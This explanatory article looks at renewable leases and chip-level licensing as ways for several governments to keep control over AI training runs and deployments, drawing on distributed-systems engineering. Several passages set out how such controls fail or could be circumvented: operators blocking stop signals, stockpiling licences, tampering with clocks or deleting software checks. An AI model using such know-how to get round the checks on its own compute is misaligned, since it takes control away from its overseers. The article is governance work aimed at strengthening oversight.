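# Expiring authorizations and renewable leases for AI training runs and deployments

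## Why approval to start a training run does not give the power to stop it

In AI governance, a renewable lease is permission to train or run an AI system. It expires after a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing unless the parties that granted it renew it. Researchers have proposed leases mainly for AI chips, which would stop or slow down when the lease expired. Leases matter most for projects that several governments control together. The usual design for shared control gives each government a say in whether an activity starts, but that say gives it much less power once the activity is under way.

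Today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks. What a network has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and uses a body of data to adjust them repeatedly until the model performs better at some task. A training run is this process from start to finish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that training needs more computing than any other part of AI development. A large run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Deployment is the use of the finished model. Chips use the weights to process a user's request and produce an answer. Many copies of a model can run at once, and running one copy takes much less hardware than training did. Anyone with a readable copy of the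 weights and suitable chips can do it. A joint project whose members do not fully trust one another therefore needs to lock both the weights and the chips.

### Locks with several keys

The locks rely on cryptography. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone, or any chip, can check. In threshold signing, each party holds a share of the secret key, and they can produce a signature only if a minimum number of them, called the threshold, take part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, explains that no single party reconstructs the whole key. Decryption can work the same way, so that a locked file opens only when enough parties contribute. Multi-key control means controlling an action through such an arrangement.

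Sastry and colleagues apply the idea to AI as a shared "start switch". Manufacturers would modify AI chips so that they begin processing only when all the parties have signed the workload, the specific job the chips are to do. They cite the precedent of the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must open together. The comparison fits the start of a training run well but the rest less well, because a run goes on for weeks after the parties sign, and governments learn things and change their minds during that time.

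Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed sketch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founding members agreed. The author offers the scheme as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

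Suppose that nine states train and run AI models together, with a threshold of six. Both the politics and the engineering of this project are hypothetical. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and put multi-key control of training runs in the lowest of four feasibility classes, "speculative". He found no prototype. In one version he reviewed, all parties must approve a large run before it begins, but the run needs no further approval to continue.

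### The life of an approved run

Suppose the nine-state project wants to train a new model that builds on its last one. Its engineers specify the data, program, chips and amount of computing for the job. Enough governments vote to approve it, and six of them then use their key shares to sign the job and release the encrypted weights of the earlier model. Until the shares are combined, any government can still change its mind, and if fewer than six are willing, the job isn't signed and the training run doesn't start.

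Ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the machines in the data centre decrypt them and load them into memory. The chips check the signature on the job and begin training. The run then repeats one cycle many times: process some data, measure the error, and adjust the weights. No step in the cycle requires a key. If a government turns against the run in its third week and withholds or destroys its key share, the chips will carry on, because the weights are already readable in memory and the chips have already accepted the signature.

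A run that starts from scratch differs only in that its weights begin as random numbers, so there is nothing to decrypt and the signature on the job is the only control. The problem is, if anything, worse for a deployment, because training has a planned end, whereas a deployed model can go on answering requests for as long as the power stays on. In each case the project has given a one-off approval, meaning permission granted once, before the start, with no end date. The keys may matter again if the machines crash and the operator has to unlock a saved copy to resume, but a government can't rely on a crash happening when it wants to stop the run or deployment.

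The same sequence appears in Citadel++, a system that lets several owners of confidential data train a model together. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes the design in detail. The data owners encrypt their data, and the model's owner encrypts the model and the training program. Decryption takes place only inside a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep its contents from everyone else, including the machine's operator. Before the training loop starts, the key service passes on the keys and then discards them, so that the model's owner cannot run a second session on the same data without going back to the data owners. Discarding the keys gives the data owners no control over a session already in progress. The paper's examples of reasons to stop are technical, such as reaching the desired accuracy or a set number of iterations.

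The exception is when the parties arrange the computation so that it needs all of them throughout. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several ways to share governance like this, including model splitting and secure multi-party computation. In model splitting, each party keeps a different portion of the weights on its own machines. In secure multi-party computation, the parties compute jointly on secret shares of the weights. A party that withdraws takes with it a piece the others need, so the run can continue only while every party consents.

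According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, protected hardware adds less than 7 percent to the computation needed to run a model, and the overhead of multi-party computation is several orders of magnitude higher. A run that already fills a large data centre has no room for that much extra computation. Model splitting avoids the heavy cryptography, but every step of the calculation would have to pass between the parties' machines, so the slowest connection would probably limit the speed. For the largest models, the realistic choice is to let the chips run on readable weights, inside protected hardware or not, and to find another way to stop the computation.

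### Three ways to end a running activity

The most familiar way to stop a training run is a stop order, which someone must send and a person or device must carry out. A kill switch is a device for sending one. Stopping a run can be very simple inside a single data centre. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, the operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point.

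Cancellation works through a credential, a digital proof of permission that another system checks again later. If the parties cancel the credential, the next check fails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. An agent would present its credential whenever it dealt with another party, whose software would reject the agent if the credential were no longer valid. The agent's dealings would then fail, but it might keep running. The software can reject a cancelled credential only after it receives notice of the cancellation.

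The third way is the lease. The lease that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes resembles a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another lease. The permission reaches the chip in a signed message called a licence, which *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) defines by the computing allowance it contains.

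The differences show when something goes missing.

| | If nobody acts | If the message is lost | What the halt depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order | The activity continues | The activity continues | Someone sends the order, it arrives, and whoever holds the machines obeys |
| Cancelled credential | The credential stays valid | The credential keeps working until the checker hears of the cancellation | The activity must pass a later check, and the checker must have current information |
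| Lease | The activity ends at expiry | The activity ends at expiry, even if the parties had agreed to renew | The chip or program keeps an honest count of time or computing |

After a one-off approval, a training run continues until someone orders it to stop. It therefore continues when no decision is reached, whether because a government is undecided, a council is deadlocked, a cable has been cut, or a ministry's computers are down. A lease would expire in these cases, and the run would stop. One-off approval also requires opponents of the run to gather support for ending it. If the nine-state project required six signatures for a stop order, as it does for a start, opponents would need to find six states. Under a lease with the same threshold, supporters would need to find six states at every renewal.

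Cancelling a credential is more like issuing a stop order than it may seem. The message has to get through, and the activity has to pass a point where someone checks the credential. An agent that buys and sells passes many such points, but a training run may have none, since it can proceed for weeks inside one building without presenting a credential to anybody. *Law at the Speed of AI* also builds a lease into its credentials by limiting their validity, so that they lapse whether or not word of a cancellation gets through.

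### Where a stop order fails

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in means of proving or restricting what they do, argues that a chip's owner can block any remote stop signal because the owner controls what reaches the chip. It concludes that refusing to renew a time-limited licence is the only reliable remote off switch. Petrie (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a chip-design perspective in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, arguing that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

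To stop a training run, authorities must first find the chips, which is a large part of the difficulty. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres, but they rate location tracking built into chips as low in technological readiness. Ansari is more hopeful about software-only tracking, which he thinks needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

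In a joint project, everyone would know where the chips are, but the state that holds them could still block a shutdown. Forethought proposes kill switches in the project's data centres, accessible to the leadership of all founding members, to guard against the United States taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States. A government that had decided to seize a data centre would presumably also disconnect its switch, so the switch is weakest in the case it is meant for. Engineers could build it so that a broken connection shuts the site down, which would effectively make it a lease.

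An owner cannot get around a lease by blocking messages, because that only blocks the renewal. To continue, the owner needs a fresh licence with valid signatures, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for licences that all, or a majority, of a group of governments must sign. This gives the group multi-key control during the run, which one-off approval does not. A lease also does not require constant contact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends periodic reauthorization precisely because some AI deployments are offline some or all of the time.

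A lease also has gaps. It binds only the hardware or software that enforces it, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that chips without any such mechanism will stay in use for a long transition. If someone copies readable weights to those chips, the model can run there after every lease has expired. An owner may also try to tamper with the counter inside the chip. A stop order that people obey takes effect at once, while a lease lets the activity continue until the current permission is used up. The nine-state project would have good reason to want a stop order for speed and a lease in case someone ignores the order.

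### Accidental expiry

The drawback of a lease follows from the same rule about silence. A chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a delay, so the run stops even when the states still agree but a signature arrives late, someone forgets the date, or a faulty check rejects a valid licence. This is accidental expiry, in which the lease ends although the states still consent. Ansari lists how to handle a signatory who fails to respond among the open questions for multi-key control. One-off approval raises that question once, before anything is running, while a lease raises it at every renewal, when a missing signature would stop an active run or service.

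Someone may also stop licences from reaching the chips on purpose. Petrie considers an attacker who cuts the link between the chips and the authority that issues licences, and one who destroys all the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. He suggests making licences valid for days in case the link is cut, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as a reserve.

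The harm from an unwanted stop depends on what else the chips are doing. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects to kill switches for whole chips because they also disrupt unrelated work on the same system, and a lapsed lease on a whole chip would do the same. Sastry and colleagues warn that misuse of remote disabling could cause substantial financial losses and, in some situations, endanger people. A longer lease makes accidental stops rarer because it leaves more time to repair a link or find a missing signatory, but it also lets a run continue longer after the states have stopped agreeing to it.

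## Leases in computer systems: permission that lapses when contact is lost

Computer scientists faced the conflict between stopping by accident and stopping too late in the 1980s, when offices began connecting many workstations to one shared file server. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed short leases to keep the workstations' copies of files up to date. Leases are now standard in databases and cloud services, and the engineers who run those systems have recorded how long failures last and how programs can keep running after their leases expire.

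### Shared files and the ten-second lease

Each workstation kept copies of recently used files in a cache so that it did not have to fetch them again. A copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. The workstation could check with the server before every read that its copy was still current, which was safe but slow. Alternatively, the server could notify the workstations of each change. The Andrew file system worked this way, and it had the same weakness as a stop order. If the server could not reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation could keep using the old version. A routine check every ten minutes limited the damage.

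Gray and Cheriton's lease falls between these two designs. Their example is a typesetting program that the server stores and the workstations run, with a lease of ten seconds:

1. The workstation fetches the program and receives a ten-second lease with it. While the lease lasts, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. Five seconds later, the workstation runs the program again from its own copy, without contacting the server.
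3. Once the ten seconds are up, the workstation must renew the lease before it uses the copy again. If the file has changed, the server sends the new version.
4. When somebody installs a new version, the server asks every workstation with a current lease for approval. A workstation that approves discards its copy.
5. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits until that workstation's lease expires and then makes the change.

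In the last step, the server does not need a reply from the missing workstation, because a workstation that is still running and has a correct clock has already stopped using its copy. The same reasoning applies when a server crashes and loses its list of leases. After restarting, the server delays all changes for the length of the longest lease it had granted.

For system files that everyone reads and people rarely change, Gray and Cheriton suggest a simpler scheme, in which the server regularly broadcasts a lease extension to all workstations. When the server needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease on it to expire. This version is closest to the proposals for AI chips.

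Renewals require messages, and the number of messages depends on the length of the lease, which Gray and Cheriton call its term. They recorded which files a workstation used while it recompiled a large program, then calculated the load on the server for different terms. With a term of zero, the workstation had to check with the server before every read, and these checks made up 30 percent of the server's traffic. A ten-second term cut the checks by 90 percent and total traffic by 27 percent, leaving traffic only 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired.

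If a workstation reads a file r times a second and holds each lease for t seconds, the number of checks falls to 1/(1 + rt) of what it would be without leases. At the recorded rate of 0.864 reads a second, that is about 10 percent for a ten-second lease and 5 percent for a twenty-second one. Doubling the term therefore saves few additional checks, but it doubles the time that a crashed workstation can hold up a change. The recording covered one workstation and no changes to shared files, so the results for heavier sharing come from the model alone. Ten seconds suited an office network where a renewal took milliseconds. A renewal that needs several governments takes far more time and effort, which favours a longer term, but there too each extension saves less than the one before.

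### Chubby and the length of real failures

Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were too rare to affect average performance. Google later counted failures in Chubby, a service that relied on leases and is described in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006). Chubby helps programs on thousands of machines agree which of them is in charge of a task. The program that holds the lock is in charge.

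A Chubby installation, or cell, usually has five servers, and at least three must be running for it to work. The servers elect a master by majority vote, and those that vote for it will not elect another for a few seconds. This period is itself a lease, which the master keeps only as long as a majority keeps renewing it. The arrangement resembles the six-of-nine renewal in the hypothetical nine-state project, except that the voters are identical machines in one company.

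Each program that uses Chubby also has a lease on its session with the master, which lasts 12 seconds by default. The program renews the lease by sending a KeepAlive message, a type of heartbeat (a frequent automatic message that renews a lease). The master waits until the lease has nearly run out before replying with a later expiry time, and the program then immediately sends another KeepAlive. This exchange happens about every 7 seconds. The master may extend the lease but never shorten it. Under heavy load, the master lengthens leases to as much as 60 seconds to reduce the number of KeepAlives, which made up 93 percent of requests in a typical cell.

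If the lease runs out before a reply arrives, the program cannot determine whether the master has ended its session. Chubby then allows a grace period of 45 seconds, during which Chubby's code inside the program stops using cached data, holds back the program's requests and keeps trying to reach a master. It also warns the program that its session is in jeopardy. If contact returns in time, the program has only been delayed. Otherwise the session is over and the program must treat its locks as lost.

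Burrows and his colleagues recorded 61 outages over 700 cell-days, or about one per cell every eleven or twelve days, excluding maintenance that shut down a whole data centre. Most outages lasted 15 seconds or less, and 52 of the 61 lasted under 30 seconds. A 12-second lease with a renewal every 7 seconds leaves 5 seconds to spare when a renewal is due, and many of these outages would have lasted longer than that. The grace period raises the margin to 50 seconds, which would have covered all 52 of the shorter outages. Burrows reports that interruptions under 30 seconds did not significantly affect most of Google's applications.

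Network maintenance caused four of the nine longer outages, suspected connection problems caused two, software errors two and overload one. Burrows does not say how long they lasted. At the rate these outages occurred, a system that could tolerate only 30 seconds without Chubby would fail between four and five times a year. Conditions were favourable because the machines were mostly in one building and no person had to sign anything, so governments would need much more time.

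The damage from a short interruption depended heavily on how developers had prepared for it. One team's system started recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes on hundreds of machines whenever Chubby elected a new master, although an election typically took a few seconds. Many other developers wrote their applications to crash when Chubby reported a change of master. Burrows concludes that developers tend to treat such a service as if it were always available, and Google began reviewing how its teams planned to use Chubby.

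### How much delay a lease allows, and how long it runs on

Let T be the length of a lease and R the time between renewals, with R shorter than T. Each renewal allows the activity to run for another T. The next renewal is due after R, when T − R of the lease remains. This remainder is the slack, the longest delay that does no harm:

slack = T − R

Now suppose that the parties withdraw their consent and refuse the next renewal. The activity continues until the current lease ends, and the time it continues after consent has gone is the overrun. If the parties change their minds just after a renewal, the whole of T is still to run. If they do so just before the next renewal is due, T − R is left. So:

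T − R ≤ overrun ≤ T

The shortest possible overrun therefore equals the slack, whatever the values of T and R. If a chip keeps working for twelve hours when a signature is late, it will also keep working for at least twelve hours after the parties have decided to stop. The parties can shorten the longest overrun, which equals the slack plus R, by renewing more often.

A 13-hour lease with a renewal every hour has 12 hours of slack and an overrun of between 12 and 13 hours. The overrun averages 12.5 hours if the parties are equally likely to change their minds at any moment. An operator that requests a renewal every hour has twelve chances to get one, at hours 1 to 12, before the lease ends. The table compares this lease with two others.

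| Length of lease (T) | Time between renewals (R) | Slack | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 1 hour | 12 hours | 12 to 13 hours |
| 13 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour | 1 to 13 hours |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 to 2 hours |

Renewing a 13-hour lease every 12 hours instead of every hour is a poor tradeoff, because it cuts the slack to one hour without shortening the longest overrun. It does let the parties sign twice a day instead of 24 times. No government could hold 24 votes a day, so hourly renewals would have to be automatic, and a government would withdraw by switching off its own signing machine.

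An unattended machine might then go on signing long after anyone had considered whether it should. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) describes a similar fault in databases where several servers hold the same data and elect a leader. A leader whose disk has failed can no longer do any work, but it may keep renewing its lease, which prevents another server from taking over. In the paper's design, a leader can renew only by recording new data on a majority of the servers, so a leader that can't work loses its lease. A heartbeat from a government would similarly be better evidence of current approval if it depended on a recent decision by an official.

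Twelve hours of slack is long compared with Chubby's outages, but some failures last for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one that hit Amazon's cloud computing business in October 2025. A management program keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks depended on a database called DynamoDB, which became unreachable at 11:48 PM. Over the next two and a half hours, leases across the affected region gradually ran out.

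Engineers restored the database at 2:25 AM, but the leases were not restored with it. So many servers needed new ones at once that requests timed out before the program could complete them, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again. Restoring the leases took longer than the original fault had lasted. With 12 hours of slack, none of the leases would have run out. A project with thousands of AI chips could have the same problem if all their licences expired together, so it would help to spread out the renewal dates and rehearse a mass renewal.

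### Clock error, grace periods and shutdown time

The two formulas assume perfect clocks and instant stops. Gray and Cheriton worked out which clock errors matter. If the holder's clock runs slow, the holder keeps using a lease that has already ended, and if the server's clock runs fast, the server acts before the holder has stopped. The opposite errors only make the holder renew earlier than it needs to. The clocks don't have to show the same time, as long as the difference in their speeds stays within a known limit.

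Let ε be the most that the chip's clock can gain or lose during one lease, G the length of any grace period in which the chip keeps computing, and D the time the chip needs to shut down. The guaranteed slack becomes T − R − ε + G, and the overrun lies between T − R − ε + G + D and T + ε + G + D.

Suppose that the 13-hour lease has a clock error of up to one minute, a grace period of 30 minutes and a shutdown time of 10 minutes. The slack is now 12 hours 29 minutes, and the overrun is between 12 hours 39 minutes and 13 hours 41 minutes. Delivery time reduces the slack, so a licence that takes ten minutes to arrive leaves ten minutes less. Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease shorter than its delivery time is worse than none, because it expires before the holder can use it and still delays everyone else.

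During Chubby's grace period, a program keeps its session but cannot use the service. AI chips could do the same by halting the calculation at expiry and keeping the weights in memory for another half hour. If the chips kept computing, the grace period would simply lengthen the lease. In the example, halting at expiry would reduce the overrun to between 12 hours 9 minutes and 13 hours 11 minutes, and the calculation could resume without a restart if a licence arrived during the grace period.

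Clocks on the Amazon servers that Davis and colleagues tested were off by less than 50 millionths of a second on average, compared with 4 thousandths for Google's system in 2012. Their method represents the current time as a short interval that must contain the true time. A server treats a lease as expired only when that whole interval is later than the latest time the lease could have ended. For a 13-hour lease, clock errors this small don't matter unless someone is tampering with the clock.

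### Programs that wake up after their lease has ended

A lease also depends on its holder noticing when it ends. Kleppmann (2016), criticising a locking method called Redlock, shows how a non-malicious program can fail to notice. Program A obtains a lease on a file, reads it and prepares a change. It then freezes, perhaps because the system has paused it to clear unused memory. While it is frozen, the lease runs out, and program B obtains a new one and changes the file. Program A then resumes where it stopped and overwrites B's change.

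Such pauses are usually brief, but Kleppmann cites cases that lasted several minutes. A delayed message can do the same harm, and in one incident at the software-hosting company GitHub, messages spent about 90 seconds in the network. The program can't solve the problem by checking its lease just before it writes, because it can freeze between the check and the write.

A mistake of this kind set off the AWS outage. A program that updated DynamoDB's network addresses checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays, during which another copy of the program applied a newer plan. The slow copy did not check again and overwrote the newer plan with its older one. A clean-up process then deleted the outdated plan and with it every address for the service.

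Kleppmann's remedy is the fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants a lease. Program A receives 33 and program B receives 34, and each sends its number with every write. Once the storage server has accepted a write numbered 34, it rejects anything numbered 33. The developers of etcd, an open-source system for coordinating servers, publish a small demonstration of the fault and the repair. Redlock's designer replied to Kleppmann, who granted that the reply made some good points but kept to his conclusion. Their dispute was specifically about Redlock. Burrows had described the danger of late requests ten years earlier, and Chubby had a similar remedy. Programs attached a string to their requests, and other servers could check it. For servers that could not, Chubby stopped other programs from taking a lost lock for up to a minute, a measure Burrows calls imperfect.

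All these remedies place the protection outside the program that holds the lease. Fencing tokens alone would not be enough for AI leases. The storage server in Kleppmann's example rejects token 33 because it has already received token 34. If governments stop renewing a training run's lease, nobody receives a higher token, so the old one remains the latest and would still be accepted. Whatever enforces an AI lease must therefore also check the expiry date.

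### Why the training software should not check its own lease

The simplest way to enforce an AI lease would be to have the training software check its licence every few minutes and exit when it expires. But the operator runs that software and could delete the check. Lease code is also easy to get wrong by accident. Davis and colleagues list faults in two widely used database programs that can make a server trust a lease it no longer holds. All were still open when they wrote, though users had reported some of them in 2016.

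Running the software in a sealed part of the processor stops the operator from altering it, but that isn't enough to enforce a lease either. *SecureLease* (2022) notes that an attacker who cannot modify a sealed program can still run it as often as they like. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) examines an operator who can also interfere with the program's timekeeping by setting the clock back, slowing it down, or freezing the program between checking the lease and acting on it. If the program asks a separate security chip for the time, the operator can delay the answer until the lease has expired.

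Trach and colleagues require the granter to treat a lease as valid whenever the holder does. Their system relies on its measurement of time only while nothing interrupts the sealed program, and it tests the clock's speed against instructions whose duration the operator can't change. It also joins the lease check to the action that depends on it, so an interruption cancels both. In most of their tests, the timer added at most 5 percent to the running time. The design shows that a lease can remain reliable under a hostile operator, but only with support from the processor, which Trach and colleagues assume has no faults.

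For AI, the check should therefore be in something that the operator needs and cannot rewrite. The chip is one candidate. If it checks its licence at short intervals, it can do only a little work after the licence expires. Freezing the training software does not help the operator, because the chip checks again when the software resumes. A lease measured in computation would use a counter of the work done instead of a clock.

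The other candidate is the key service, which releases the keys to the encrypted weights. It can run on machines outside the operator's control and use its own clock. Withholding the keys would prevent an operator from starting a deployment or resuming a run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model in training. But it would not stop a run already under way, which only a check in the chip can do. The same limitation made the AWS outage less serious than it might have been, because servers without a lease could not start new jobs but jobs already running on them continued unharmed.

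## AI chips that stop working without a new licence

Researchers use the term "offline licensing" for a licence check inside the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, because a licence can reach it by any route. Two American research organisations set out the idea in January 2024, RAND in one report and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Both reports dealt with enforcing US export controls on AI chips. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, because nobody would send it another.

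In the CNAS proposal, every data-centre AI chip contains a security module that blocks the chip unless it has an up-to-date licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The module also checks that the chip's built-in software is current, so a missed update could stop a chip whose licence was still valid.

Licence renewal could depend on safety test results as well as on who owns the chip. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) quotes Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, as suggesting that a developer might be able to deploy a model only if it scored above a set threshold in a safety evaluation. States in a joint project could apply the same rule to training by agreeing in advance which test results would justify the next licence.

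*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, applies the mechanism to AI models in general. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would license a limited amount of training or use, measured in time, arithmetic operations or possibly the amount of text processed. If the amounts are small, a model's licence needs almost continuous renewal, and the governor can turn the model off by withholding the next licence. Aguirre adds in a note that the chips could require signatures from a set number of governors, the arrangement the hypothetical nine-state project would need.

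### A licence for a million billion clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing design meant to be as simple as possible. The design changes only the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip, so a manufacturer could add it to chips already sold.

A chip works in steps timed by an internal clock, and each tick is a clock cycle. Petrie's licence is a small file with three entries: the number of cycles it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for, and a serial number of its own. The authority that grants the licence signs the file. His example allows 10^15 cycles, or a million billion. The chip then follows a loop:

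1. When the chip starts up, or when it has used its whole allowance, it looks in its memory for a new licence. It accepts one only if the identity number matches, the serial number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a reasonable amount and the signature is genuine.
2. If it finds no such licence, it displays an error message asking for more and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance. The owner can then use the chip normally.
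4. The chip subtracts cycles from the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

The record in step 3 prevents an owner from reusing a licence. It has to be stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off and that the owner can't rewrite. One option is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, and he could not tell from public documents how much secure memory was left on Nvidia's H100, his example chip.

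This shortage would limit how short a lease could be. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, burns one for each licence and stays in service for five years, each licence must last 18 days on average. With 500 fuses, the average could be less than four days. If a chip has no suitable memory, Petrie suggests that it create a new random request each time it starts and wait for the authority to sign that request. The owner would then need to contact the authority after every restart.

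A chip loses its remaining allowance when its power is cut. An allowance of 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, an assumed speed for a chip of this type, so a power cut at a random moment would erase 3.4 days of it on average. The chip can carry on if it has another licence in memory, but otherwise it has to wait for a new one. After a power cut across a whole data centre, thousands of chips would need new licences at once, much as Amazon's servers did in 2025.

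Measures against tampering can also end a lease by accident. Petrie suggests that the chip compare several readings of its own activity and discard the rest of its allowance if they disagree, which would also happen if a meter were faulty.

### Computing budgets and calendar dates

A licence for 10^15 cycles lasts 6.8 days only if the chip runs at full speed throughout. The table compares this licence with one that ends after 6.8 days however much the chip has run.

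| What the chip does | Licence for 6.8 days | Licence for 10^15 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at full speed | Ends after 6.8 days and 10^15 cycles | Ends after 6.8 days and 10^15 cycles |
| Runs at half speed | Ends after 6.8 days, with half the work done | Ends after 13.6 days, with all the work done |
| Stays on with its clock stopped | Ends after 6.8 days, with no work done | Does not end |

States that stopped renewing a cycle budget would thus know how much more work the chips could do, but not when the chips would finish it. For a training run, the amount of work may be more useful to know, since it determines how far the run can advance. Keep the Future Human proposes that developers report any model whose training and operation take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it estimates that about 1,000 H100 chips can perform 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a training run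 of 10^25 operations would take 116 days and each chip would use 17 of Petrie's example licences, so each round of licences would take the run about 6 percent of the way. If the states refused the eighth round, the run would stop about 41 percent of the way through, however slowly the operator ran the chips. The estimate is for chips running a finished model, and chips usually perform fewer operations per cycle in training, so a real run of this size would probably need more rounds.

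With a computing budget, an operator waiting for a late licence can also slow the chips down to gain time without using more computation than the states approved. An allowance that would last one day at full speed lasts four days at a quarter of that speed. The operator loses some progress but avoids a complete halt.

The drawback of counting cycles is that permission can outlast the circumstances in which the states gave it. A government that had seized a data centre could leave the chips idling for months and use the remaining allowance whenever it chose. A licence could guard against this by ending after a set amount of work or on a set date, whichever came first. But to enforce a date, a chip needs a clock that its owner cannot slow down or set back. Trach and colleagues tried to solve this problem for sealed programs. Petrie chose cycles partly because every AI chip can already count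 them. He regarded them as the closest substitute for time in use, and he wanted only to switch chips on or off, without finer control over what they did.

### Licences that the owner has saved

Petrie recommends that a chip store several licences so that a late delivery does not interrupt its work. The stored licences would also keep the chip running after the authority had stopped issuing new ones, and the authority would have no reliable way to cancel them. An owner who had saved ten of the example licences could run a chip at full speed for another 68 days after the current one ended.

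His remedy is to require each chip to report which licences it has used before it gets new ones. The chip would sign the report with its own secret key, a process called attestation. The authority could then refuse to send more licences to an owner who was stockpiling them.

With such reports, the nine states could limit every chip to the licence in use and one spare. When a chip started on its spare, the owner would report this and ask for the next licence, which could arrive up to 6.8 days after the request without interrupting the work. If the states withdrew their consent, the chip would run for another 6.8 to 13.6 days at full speed.

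The authority could also ask for other evidence at each renewal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips that can accurately report their location would let owners show that they had not passed the chips on to a prohibited buyer. If every renewal required a location report, a missing chip would lose its permission within one or two licence periods. But each added condition creates another way for a chip to stop working by mistake when everyone still wants it to run.

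### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware is quick to change, but it concentrates the protection in a few places. In 2025 Petrie proposed building thousands of copies of the licence check into the circuits of future chips. Each copy, which he calls a security block, would control a small but essential part of the chip's work. One block might be a switch that sends data left or right according to the data's address. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

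Each block is a dead man's switch, which stops the block unless its permission is renewed, because an "off" signal might not arrive. Each block keeps its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the power comes on. To get permission, the block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authority, which signs a separate licence for each one. When its licence comes back, the block checks that the licence matches the number and that the signature is genuine, then adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops working at zero.

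Each licence works for only one random number, so these blocks don't need a permanent record of old licences or a supply of fuses. An owner also can't collect licences in advance, because the blocks haven't yet produced the numbers those licences would need to match. An owner could still build up a large allowance inside the chip by requesting licences very often, but the authority would see how many requests came in, and the whole allowance would disappear if the chip lost power.

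The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, each made of roughly four transistors, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of them.

Reliability may be a bigger difficulty than size. Petrie points out that if any part of an AI chip is broken, the overall result will be faulty. This makes the blocks hard to get around, but it also means that a single block without a licence could spoil a legitimate user's work. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, and a block fails to get its licence once in a million attempts. About ten blocks would then fail at every renewal, probably on ten different chips. The blocks would need to be able to retry several times before their allowances ran out.

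Petrie also wants each chip to contain several kinds of block, so that a flaw in one kind does not compromise the whole chip. One alternative replaces random numbers with a combination of the block's identity and a count of the licences it has used. It burns a fuse for each licence, and Petrie allows 2,000 fuses for daily licences over five years.

Another kind of block uses no cryptography. The authority and the block share a secret of 10,000 binary digits, and each licence reveals 50 of them in positions that the block picks at random. Because every licence gives away part of the secret, Petrie would renew these blocks monthly and allows for about 100 licences in five years, with 60 for the monthly renewals and about 40 for restarts. In a chip with both daily and monthly blocks, the daily blocks would normally stop the chip first. If they failed, the monthly blocks would still stop it some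 weeks later.

In the main design, the public key that a block uses to check signatures is built into the circuit, so nobody can alter it after the chip leaves the factory. That also fixes the signing authority for the life of the chip. Threshold signing makes this less rigid, because a group can have a single public key and redistribute the secret shares among its members without changing that key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that the theft of one key would not unlock every chip.

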